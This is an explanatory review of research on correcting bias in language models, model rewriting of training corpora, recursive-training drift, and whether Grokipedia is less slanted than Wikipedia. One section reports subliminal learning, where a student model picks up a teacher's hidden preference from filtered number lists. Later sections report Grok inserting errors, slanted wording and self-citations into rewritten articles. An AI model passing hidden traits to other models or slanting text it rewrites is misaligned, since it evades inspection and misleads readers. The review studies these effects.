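Llama 3.1 also got 4.0 points worse on unclear questions about disability and 5.6 points worse on those about sexual orientation. The other two models did not get significantly worse on either topic.

Paraschou and colleagues interpret this as bias spilling over from one attribute to others. The training may instead have made the models more likely to name a person. That would improve their answers when the scene makes clear who the right person is and worsen them when it doesn't, which matches the results for appearance. The accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes. If a model wrongly blamed thin people as often as fat people, it would be guessing more, but it wouldn't be more biased against either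 group. So this is good evidence that a correction can do harm on a topic it didn't target, but weaker evidence that it moved a bias there.

Editing a model or its instructions can also cause side effects like these. Chand and colleagues saw stereotypes worsen on topics they hadn't targeted, and they suspect that models represent different social groups in overlapping ways. If so, a developer may be unable to change one association without affecting others.

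### Why a correction can go too far

How easily training overshoots depends on how it uses the examples. Suppose a model choosing between a stereotyped sentence and its opposite gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If developers train it to predict equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, the average penalty is smallest when each has a probability of 50%, which gives training a natural stopping point.

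Direct preference optimisation, the method used in the gender experiment, works differently. It trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and for each pair the penalty is

penalty = log(1 + e^(−βm))

where m is how much training has raised the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one, and β is a setting that controls how strongly the model may depart from its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1 and every pair marks the opposite of the stereotype as better. The two sentences become equally likely when m reaches about 0.85, but by then the penalty has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.65. At m = 10 it is 0.31, and the model finds the opposite more than 9,000 times as likely as the stereotype. The penalty keeps falling after the model reaches balance, so developers have to stop the training at the right moment or include pairs that pull the other way.

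Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, found that preference training could reverse Llama 3's bias. Its stereotype score kept falling during training and went below the neutral score of 50 unless they chose the settings carefully. Training on a balanced mix of sentences rarely took the score below 50, but it also corrected less of the original bias. One-sided examples reversed the bias even with ordinary training. After Llama 3 was trained only on sentences that contradicted stereotypes, its gender score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 60.3 to 40.1, almost as far below 50 as it had been above.

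BiasUnlearn is a training method designed to prevent this. It lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences and raises the probability of their opposites, while keeping the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. It also includes some of the opposites among the sentences to be unlearned, which slows the correction. During training, the method checks each topic's score separately. If a score falls below 50, the two sets of sentences swap roles, so training pushes the score back up.

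Llama 3's overall score on StereoSet fell from 67.7 to 51.7, and all four topics ended between 49.9 and 54.7. Its scores on CrowS-Pairs, which wasn't used in training, also ended close to 50 for gender, race and religion. The safeguards made a difference in a test on GPT-2, where the score after 1,000 steps was 53.7 with the full method but 44.7 when the sentences to be unlearned didn't include the opposites.

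BiasUnlearn can only prevent reversals that it measures. StereoSet has no items on age or disability, so a new bias against older people wouldn't trigger a swap. The method also assumes that a StereoSet stereotype score of 50 is the right target.

### Why stereotype scores hardly move

Ordinary post-training leaves stereotype scores almost unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Mistral's StereoSet score went from 65.19 to 65.23 after post-training, and Llama 3's went from 67.69 to 66.04. Yahia and colleagues also found little change in Olmo 2. Yet the same kind of training can change hiring choices a lot.

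A stereotype test measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which it learns in pretraining. Post-training teaches the model to respond to instructions, and a hiring test measures the decisions it makes when instructed. A model may still assign a higher probability to a sentence about a lazy immigrant than to one about a hard-working immigrant, because that matches its corpus, and yet choose the immigrant's CV. Post-training may have changed how the model makes decisions without changing the association between immigrants and laziness.

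Liu and colleagues found some support for this. They took the weight changes that BiasUnlearn had produced in a base model and added them to the post-trained version. Llama 3's score fell from 66.0 to 50.8, about as close to 50 as if they had corrected the post-trained model directly. Post-training therefore seems to have left the stereotypes in much the same place.

The scoring also contributes, because a stereotype score doesn't change when a preference weakens without disappearing. Base models choose between applicants almost at random, which leaves plenty of room for post-training to change their choices. None of these studies gave the same models both a stereotype test and a hiring test, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. A developer who runs only one of these tests after post-training could miss either remaining stereotypes or a new hiring preference.

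### Is favouring a disadvantaged group a bias?

If the baseline is equal treatment, a model that prefers a woman to an equally qualified man is biased. Kitahara and Yamaguchi take this view and call such a preference a departure from judging on merit, whichever group it favours.

Others may see the preference for Black candidates as a remedy, whether or not it is legal. Human employers respond far less often to applications from Black candidates than to those from White candidates, so a small preference at one stage could offset part of a disadvantage at another. Suppose a model shortlists Black candidates at a rate 9% higher than equally qualified White candidates, and a recruiter then calls back the shortlisted Black candidates at a rate 32% lower. Black candidates would still get about 26% fewer callbacks. On this view, candidates should have an equal chance over the whole process, so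 correcting the model to treat everyone alike would make the outcome less fair. The argument is weaker if the model makes the final choice.

The preference could also reflect an accurate inference, since someone who reached the same level of skill despite more obstacles may be more capable than their CV suggests. The post-trained models gave all three disadvantaged groups more credit for the same general skills, but Wang and colleagues say it remains open whether the models' assumptions about the groups are accurate. Employers could test this by comparing how well the people they hired performed.

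The models' actual pattern of bias is a poor remedy for discrimination by human employers. Among the three groups, disabled people face the largest penalty from employers, and the models penalise them too. Women already have a slight advantage with employers, and the models give them the largest boost. That boost could be defended because callbacks are only one part of a career and the models favoured women most in better-paid occupations. But this wouldn't justify penalising disabled and older applicants.

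For disabled people, equal treatment may not be the right goal either. An applicant who uses a wheelchair may need the employer to change the workplace, and treating that person like everyone else could keep them out of the job. Examples that teach a model to ignore a disability would then only partly correct the bias. A developer who wants to help disadvantaged applicants would have to decide which groups need help, how much and at what stage, and then check that the model provides it. None of these studies found evidence that developers chose the preferences the studies measured.

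## What does a model add when it rewrites text?

A model trained on rewritten text learns from another model's wording, and possibly from its mistakes and opinions. Developers already use models to rewrite text on a huge scale, mostly to get more useful training data from the web.

### How a rewriting pipeline works

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, describe a pipeline called ReWire, which has four steps:

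1. Start with web pages that have passed simple rules against spam and repetition.
2. Instruct Llama 3.3 to work out each page's purpose, reason about how to achieve it, and write an improved version.
3. Score the new versions with a classifier and keep the top 10%.
4. Mix these with an equal amount of text from the top 10% of the original pages.

About 82% of the rewritten pages that were kept came from originals that the quality filter would have thrown away. Rewriting might therefore restore content from some of the people whose pages filters remove, though in the model's words.

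According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of training text. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, more tokens than Olmo 3's entire pretraining used.

The Chinese developer Moonshot rewrote factual text for its model Kimi K2. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that the model could then train on several wordings of the same fact instead of one repeated sentence. Moonshot rewrote long texts in chunks and checked that the meaning had not changed. Online notes titled *kimi K2* report that accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 23.8% with repeated text and 28.9% with ten rephrasings.

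### Does the meaning survive?

ReWire lets Llama "fill in the gaps" from its own knowledge. The rewritten texts resembled the originals less than plain paraphrases did, especially when the original was very short or a jumble such as a product list. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of invented facts, but adding the rewritten text improved their models' scores on truthfulness tests.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) tried to keep rewritten text closer to its source. They trained a small model with rewards for raising a page's quality score, staying close to its meaning, keeping its structure, and adding no more than 25% to its length. When they compared 30,000 pages before and after rewriting, about 95% of the key points remained. The model dropped up to 92% fewer points than earlier methods that relied on instructions alone. Yu and Xiong still warn that rewritten text may reflect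 the rewriter's biases.

A rewrite can keep a passage's key point but change how strongly it is claimed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the meaning was the same. In a second test, a model also reworded the rest of each passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In a third, the judges saw the reworded passages with a checklist that told them to look for changes in certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly accepted as having the same meaning.

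| Judge | Altered qualifier only | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

In one case DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but approved the passage, calling the shift minor. The checklist is a simple remedy, though Kaliutau didn't test whether it also makes judges reject faithful paraphrases. Because he planted the changes himself, the results measure how often judges miss them, not how often rewriters make them.

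Models that rewrite text also lose details when nothing has been planted. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 language model versions. The rewrites stayed close to the originals by a standard measure of similarity, but they dropped some of the numbers and capitalised terms, and how many they dropped depended on the version.

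Small changes like these could add up to a political slant. For example, a rewriter might turn "some economists expect the tax to cost jobs" into "economists expect the tax to cost jobs". Strengthening claims in this way makes the corpus overconfident, and doing it more often for one side also makes the corpus slanted. Neither study tested for this.

### Can a model correct the text it learned from?

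Musk's plan looks circular, because Grok learned what is true from the same kind of text it would be judging. If nine pages in ten repeat a false claim, pretraining teaches the model that the claim is likely. The model might then rewrite the tenth page to match, which would make the corpus worse.

But a model can be more accurate than a typical page it learned from. Suppose three pages each have an 80% chance of giving the right year for a battle, there are only two candidate years, and the pages make their mistakes independently. The year that most of them give is right with probability

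0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three web pages are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a model that goes with the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If two of the pages copied the third, the figure stays at 80%. Web pages often copy one another, so a model that counts them can be very confident and wrong.

An independent check lets a model correct text without relying only on what it learned in training. If a page says that a village's growth from 400 people to 500 was a 20% rise, the model can calculate that it was 25%. It can also check a quotation against the original speech. Code is even easier to check, because a developer can run a program before and after rewriting to see whether it still works. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists code rewriting among the sources of Mellum2's training data.

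Contradictions are a good place to start looking for errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford that takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting claims. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received his title in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation 23 years earlier.

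CLAIRE checked 700 randomly chosen facts and flagged 44. People confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the sample (99% interval: 1.6% to 5.0%), and the true rate may be higher because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

These results support using a model to find errors much more than letting it fix them unsupervised. A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong, but not which one. Suppose the flagged fact was wrong in about half of the 23 cases, and the other 21 flagged facts were true. A program that changed all 44 would fix about 12 errors and spoil about 32 true statements. A sensible corrector would check a third source first, but the example shows why correcting a fact requires more evidence than flagging it.

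On a harder set of facts, CLAIRE's automatic scores ranked a contradictory fact above a consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would probably do better. CLAIRE was already useful when people made the decisions. In a small study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

### Emphasis, wording and omission

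More than half of the contradictions Semnani and colleagues collected were about numbers, and many involved dates one year apart. These usually have a right answer, so a model can correct them by checking the original records.

A model that rewrites text constantly makes choices that the facts don't determine, such as whether to call a crowd that both protested and rioted "protesters" or "rioters", or whether to include an old lawsuit in a short biography. In Yu and Xiong's pipeline, removing text was the second most common change after paraphrasing. Most of the removed text was probably clutter such as advertisements, but a model could also treat the lawsuit as clutter and remove it.

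Comparing key points before and after the rewrite would show that the mention of the lawsuit was gone, but not whether it should have stayed. In these disputes, a model's "correction" reflects a preference about what readers should notice, and a more knowledgeable model would have the same problem. Researchers can at least measure which way such preferences lean across many articles, as they have for Grokipedia.

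### Can a trait pass through unrelated text?

A model may also pick up traits from text that contains no sign of them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

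Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect is fragile, so checking a rewritten corpus for visible slant may still be useful. They had teacher models produce 10,000 sequences at a time and discarded any containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. In one test with Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about animals, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed Qwen's standard opening instruction, which the student had seen throughout its training, the figure was 12.9%.

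The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added weights. The effect was weak when that set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Pretraining a successor on a rewritten corpus changes all its weights, so a hidden preference is unlikely to reach it this way. This isn't certain, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. The risk is more realistic in post-training, where a developer might use LoRA on examples that another model wrote. Visible slant can spread directly through the text, since a model trained on a million rewritten pages that use the word "rioters" will learn to use it too.

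### When models keep learning from model-written text

If Grok's successor in turn rewrote the corpus for the next model, small distortions could grow. One reason is that software often makes a model pick its likelier words even more often than the model's own probabilities suggest. A setting called temperature, T, controls this by raising the odds of one word over another to the power 1/T:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

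Suppose T is 0.9 and 90% of nurses in the original text are women, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the model's text, the odds will be about 11.5 to 1, or 92% women. If each new model learns the proportions in its training text exactly and then writes the text for the next model, the share reaches about 98% after five rounds, even though nobody has added any prejudice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a student model can exaggerate its teacher's biases.

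Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a small Qwen model and 27,752 short biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They first trained the model on the real biographies. Then, for five rounds, they had the model generate biographies and trained it on them. The model either continued the openings of real biographies or wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. In some runs they kept training the same model from round to round, and in others they restarted each round from an earlier copy.

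The researchers' gap score is the difference between how well the model recognised men's professions and how well it recognised women's. A larger score means more unequal treatment.

| How the model wrote and trained | After real text | Highest | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed openings, same model continued | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed openings, restarted each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
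| Wrote whole biographies, same model continued | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Wrote whole biographies, restarted each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four versions, but in the third it later shrank almost to its starting size. By then the model had become worse at recognising professions overall, so the smaller gap was not much of an improvement. Training on the real biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so model-written text wasn't the only cause of bias.

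Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. The first round supports them, since the gap in the top row of the table rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Their other evidence, that the model kept getting better at predicting text, is weaker because they measured this on each round's own training data, and model-written text is easier to predict. Over five rounds, the general knowledge score fell from 42.1% to 32.1%.

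In the same run, the model's gender stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 57.8 to 55.6 as the gap in recognising professions grew. A developer who checked only the stereotype score would have thought the model was becoming slightly less biased.

When models are trained on text from earlier models, the change in political slant can depend on the slant of the original data. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 20 generations of small models on tweets by US senators mixed with tweets written by earlier models. They varied the share of left-wing and right-wing tweets and had Llama 3.3 rate the political lean of the models' output. A strong lean in either direction shrank, a moderate left lean grew, and a moderate right lean turned into a left one.

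This would make sense if the models pulled everything towards a point slightly left of centre, whatever the senators had written. That would be substitution, although where Llama places the centre may have affected the ratings. The main change was that neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Someone who wants a moderate chatbot might welcome this, but the models were getting worse at representing what senators say.

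Rewriting should drift more slowly than this because the model works from a source text, but the source also limits what the model can correct. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama rewrite toxic sentences without changing their meaning, the stereotypes mostly remained.

### Mixing in the original text

Keeping original text in the training data can stop the drift. In the nurse example, if half of each round's text is original and half comes from the latest model, the share of women in the training data settles at about 92% instead of climbing towards 100%.

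Kovač and colleagues saw something similar with a large collection of ordinary tweets. When models wrote only a sixteenth of the new text in each generation, quality and variety barely changed over 20 generations. Losses were larger when the share was an eighth or a quarter, then levelled off when it reached about half. But there may be no proportion that is safe for every kind of text, since the largest losses on Wikipedia articles came at intermediate proportions.

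Mixing also makes models more capable. The table shows average scores on 22 tests, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The first two rows come from Nguyen and colleagues and the third from Yu and Xiong.

| Rewriting method and size of the trained model | Original text only | Rewritten text only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWire, 1 billion weights | 28.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| ReWire, 3 billion weights | 36.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 |
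| RePro, 400 million weights | 19.0 | 20.2 | 21.7 |

The mix was best each time, perhaps partly because original web pages add variety. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words and found more in original web pages than in any of the model-written text they compared. Yu and Xiong noticed that ReWire often inserts stock phrases such as "To understand the context of the". Training only on such text would expose a model to fewer of the ways people write.

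Mixing in the original text, however, also brings back its errors. If a rewriter fixes a false claim on every page and the developer then adds an equal amount of uncorrected text, the next model may still be trained on the false claim about half the time. Musk's plan to delete errors would work best without the originals, but the risk of drift is also greatest without them.

Smaller edits would ease this conflict. Yu and Xiong compared their method, RePro, with ProX, which cleans up pages through limited operations such as deletion. With a model of 1.4 billion weights, the average score was 28.6 for original text, 29.0 with ProX and 29.7 with RePro, so limited edits improved the score less than full rewriting did. ProX removes junk and doesn't check facts, but a developer could correct a wrong date in the same limited way, by changing only the date and recording the source for it. The page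 would keep its author's wording, and an outsider could check the change.

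## Is Grokipedia less slanted than Wikipedia?

Grokipedia is the largest public test of whether a model can remove bias from a body of text by rewriting it, and anyone can compare its articles with Wikipedia's. The comparison has to start with Wikipedia's own slant, because moving a left-leaning article to the right could make it more balanced.

### How far does Wikipedia lean?

Most measurements find that Wikipedia has a mild to moderate lean to the left. For the Manhattan Institute's report *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), David Rozado collected passages that mentioned any of 1,628 political names and terms, and had GPT-3.5 label how positively each passage used them. Left-leaning US politicians, Supreme Court justices, American journalists and Western prime ministers were treated more positively than their right-leaning counterparts, but there was no real difference for British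 MPs or American think tanks. In a review with the same title for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Tilman Bayer (2024) credited the report with "ample quantitative evidence".

Wikipedia's choice of news sources leans the same way. In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2022) scored outlets by the politics of their Facebook followers, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. The average across 4.9 million citations was −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal. The lean remained when the researchers accounted for ratings of each outlet's reliability, so it doesn't seem to arise only because editors prefer reliable outlets that happen to have liberal readers.

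Wikipedia's lean is also old. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* describes how Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched Wikipedia's political articles for 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. The articles used more of the Democrats' phrases, such as "estate tax" rather than the Republicans' "death tax", although Yang and Colavizza note that this lean weakened over time.

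As with the lean in the training corpora, none of this shows how much of the text is false.

### Which articles Grok rewrote

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole encyclopedia, within three days of its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia.

To measure how much the text had changed, they split each article into short passages and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two passages with lists a and b,

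similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a when treated as an arrow in space. Identical passages score 1. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and the rest 0.77. Some articles without the notice were still copies. The entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996". The measure also misses small changes that matter, since replacing "protesters" with "rioters" would barely move it.

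In a random sample of 30,000 articles, most of those on biology, computing, sport and literature carried the notice. Most on politics, history, religion, business and people's lives did not, so Grok had probably rewritten them more freely. Among articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics, 93.1% lacked the notice. A team led by Ortal Hadad found a similar pattern. *To wiki, perchance to groki* (Bayer and Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that in the team's data, Grok more often rewrote pages with recent controversy and many references, and more often copied very popular pages.

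Grok was also more likely to rewrite the articles that Wikipedia rates highest for quality. That is odd if the main aim is to delete errors, though a long, well-sourced article also gives a model more material to work with.

### How the sources changed

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare the two encyclopedias' citations. Most citations are to sources that aren't on the list, so the share in each reliability category is small.

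| Wikipedia editors' verdict on the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The list may itself be slanted. AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, found that Wikipedia's editors classed 22 of 29 right-leaning outlets as generally unreliable or worse, and 84% of left-leaning ones as generally reliable. If the editors rate conservative outlets unfairly, an encyclopedia that cites those outlets more often will seem to have worse sources even if it doesn't.

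Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sources in the upper part of that scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sources in the lowest fifth of the scale were three times as common in Grokipedia, though still only 0.03% of citations. They included 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Wikipedia didn't cite at all. So the decline in quality isn't only a product of Wikipedia's list. (Triedman works part-time for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but did this study independently.)

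Other changes were harder to class as better or worse. Nineteen of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But Grokipedia also had 1,050 links to people's conversations with Grok. One of these, cited to support a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. This is circular, because Grok was citing its own earlier answer as evidence.

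Musk's best result is on the political leaning of the sources. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with Grokipedia's versions. They scored each article by the average leaning of the news outlets it linked to, from −1 for left to 1 for right. The articles fell into two groups. The leaning hardly changed in the near-copies, but it tended to move right in those Grok had rewritten heavily, especially articles about history and religion. A later version of the work has appeared in the journal PNAS, according to Trinity College Dublin's May 2026 announcement, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*.

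Even the heavily rewritten articles cited mostly left-leaning outlets, so Grok did not reverse the slant in sources. If the baseline is an even balance of sources, Grokipedia is less slanted than Wikipedia. But the score is assigned to the outlet as a whole, so a football report in a liberal newspaper counts as left-leaning. The score also doesn't measure how an article uses its sources, and a writer can cite the *New York Times* for every fact about a politician and still produce a hostile biography.

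### Measuring the slant of the text

In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) used a classifier trained on newspaper articles to estimate the political slant of every sentence in Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left on average, but Grokipedia's were further right than Wikipedia's on all six topics and leaned slightly right on gun control and cannabis.

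Six pairs of articles are far too few to describe an encyclopedia. The classifier's labels are also open to question. One Grokipedia sentence it marked as left-leaning reported that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults and revived calls for federal action. Someone who strongly opposes gun control could have written that sentence, so the classifier may have been responding to the subject more than to the writer's opinion.

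Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used a much larger sample of 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four language models rated each politician's whole article in both encyclopedias from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in the person's favour). The table shows how often each model gave an article a non-neutral rating.

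| Judge | Grokipedia rated biased | Wikipedia rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| Average | 39.0% | 29.7% |

All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, but they differed widely in how much they found. Across the two encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. All four gave the same rating to just 24% of articles, though their ratings were usually within a point of each other. Much of the headline difference comes from Claude's stricter ratings. Without Claude, the averages would be 23.7% for Grokipedia and 17.9% for Wikipedia.

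Vlahos and colleagues then tested which politicians benefited. Political scientists had already scored the politicians' parties on nine scales, such as economic policy, immigration and commitment to democratic norms. The researchers estimated how the rating changed along each scale with the other eight held constant.

Grokipedia's articles were most favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, with ratings 0.22 points higher for each standard deviation further right. They were also more favourable to politicians from parties committed to democratic norms, by 0.12 points, and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for LGBT people, by 0.10 points. Ratings were lower by smaller amounts for politicians from parties that support women's equality at work, are culturally inclusive or avoid populist rhetoric. Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians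 from parties that support LGBT equality, by 0.08 points, and immigration, by 0.04. None of the other seven scales, including the economic one, made a significant difference to Wikipedia's ratings.

### What if the judges are biased?

Musk could reply that models trained on left-leaning text will mistake a fair article about a conservative for a flattering one. To see how much this would matter, suppose each rating is the sum of two parts:

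rating = slant of the article + offset of the judge

Suppose a conservative politician's Wikipedia article is slightly hostile (−1) and their Grokipedia article is fair (0). A judge with an offset of +1 for conservatives would score both articles one point too high, so it would rate the hostile article as neutral (0) and the fair one as biased in the politician's favor (+1).

The difference between the two ratings is still 1, because the same offset in both cancels out. This kind of bias therefore doesn't change the finding that Grokipedia treats the economic right more favourably *than Wikipedia does*, but it could change the finding that Grokipedia is less neutral, which depends on where each judge puts zero.

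Vlahos and colleagues argue that because even Grok judges Grokipedia, its own encyclopedia, to be less neutral than Wikipedia, the slant must be in the articles and not in the judges. That conclusion is too strong, because Grok and the other three models learned from much of the same web, probably including Wikipedia, and could lean the same way. The researchers cite studies that place most leading models left of centre, with mixed results for Grok. The difference between the two encyclopedias was also smallest when Grok was the judge.

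The instructions might also have favoured Wikipedia, because they defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own policy does. When the researchers deleted the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings didn't change. The wording is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't rule out an offset that the models acquired in training. A judge might also prefer Wikipedia's dry style, and that offset wouldn't cancel because it would differ between the encyclopedias.

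Human judges would have biases too, but researchers can choose people with known, opposing biases. They could show passages to equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers without revealing the source, and see whether both groups found the same encyclopedia fairer. Vlahos and colleagues haven't yet compared their models' ratings with people's.

### Politicians moved further apart

Perhaps the most informative comparison is the newest. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of American politicians in February 2026 and again in November, when they had 1,614. A classifier estimated, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. The score for a biography is

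lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

For example, Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Wikipedia reports only that he signed it, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that a conservative wrote the sentence at almost 0 for Wikipedia's and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

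In February, 89% of the 572 biographies of Republican politicians leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The 590 biographies of Democrats hardly differed on average, with about as many leaning further left as further right. Across all 98,013 matched biographies, which covered people in every field, the average shift was only 0.002. Grokipedia's articles therefore lean further right when the subject is a Republican politician, but they don't read as conservative in general.

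The researchers next compared the leans with the politicians' votes in Congress, using a standard measure that scores each member from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive) based only on those votes. For the 1,022 politicians with a score, each one-unit increase went with a rise in lean of 0.210 in Wikipedia and 0.437 in Grokipedia, about twice as much. The ratio was similar within each party and among pairs of articles of similar length, so Grokipedia's longer articles don't explain the difference.

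The change from one encyclopedia to the other follows the equation

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

This gives a shift of 0.18 to the right for a Republican with a voting score of 0.5, and 0.05 to the left for a Democrat at −0.5. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so the more liberal Democrats moved left, the more moderate ones moved right, and Democrats on average stayed in place.

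Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. Their equation suggests some stretching and some favouritism, since the Republican in this example moves nearly four times as far as the Democrat. The doubled slope is better supported than the favouritism, because the 0.067 depends on where the voting scale has its zero, and the classifier may detect conservative wording more easily than liberal wording.

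The classifier also can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. "She voted to ban abortion" might raise the measured lean even if its author opposes the ban. Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 probably comes partly from such descriptions, and Grokipedia's could be steeper because Grok writes more about politicians' views and less about their schooling and careers. That would be a change of emphasis, which readers may or may not want. The sentence about DeWine seems to go beyond a change of emphasis, but it is only one example.

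Some evidence suggests that Grok writes more warmly about politicians than Wikipedia does. According to Vlahos and colleagues, Hadad's team compared the openings of 395 pairs of articles and found more praise and less about conflict in Grokipedia's articles on US politics. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok gave more prominence to controversies about two politicians on the left, the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal. They chose those two because the articles differed so much from Wikipedia's, so these examples may not be typical.

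Both observations would fit Koch and Posztos' results. Only the probability of a conservative author rose in Republican biographies, while the probabilities of a conservative and a liberal author rose by almost the same amount in Democratic ones. Grok may have written about Republicans as their supporters would, and about Democrats as both their supporters and their critics would. Someone would have to read and label the sentences to find out.

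Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's political interests had an effect. His campaign group, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in races involving 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the group's money. The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small extra shift, but it rules out one larger than about half the shift other Republicans got.

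### What Grokipedia does better

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reviewed both encyclopedias' articles about him. He found that Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events, neglected bigger ones and contained no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's 5,600-word article had at least 32 errors and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a namesake and credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball.

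Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. Grok found details on obscure websites and added context that Wikipedia lacked, and he thinks it can make slanted articles more balanced. Wikipedia's account of Adair is slanted by what it leaves out, and a model that searches widely can find the missing material. Editors could treat Grok's additions as suggestions and check each one, much as they did with the contradictions CLAIRE found.

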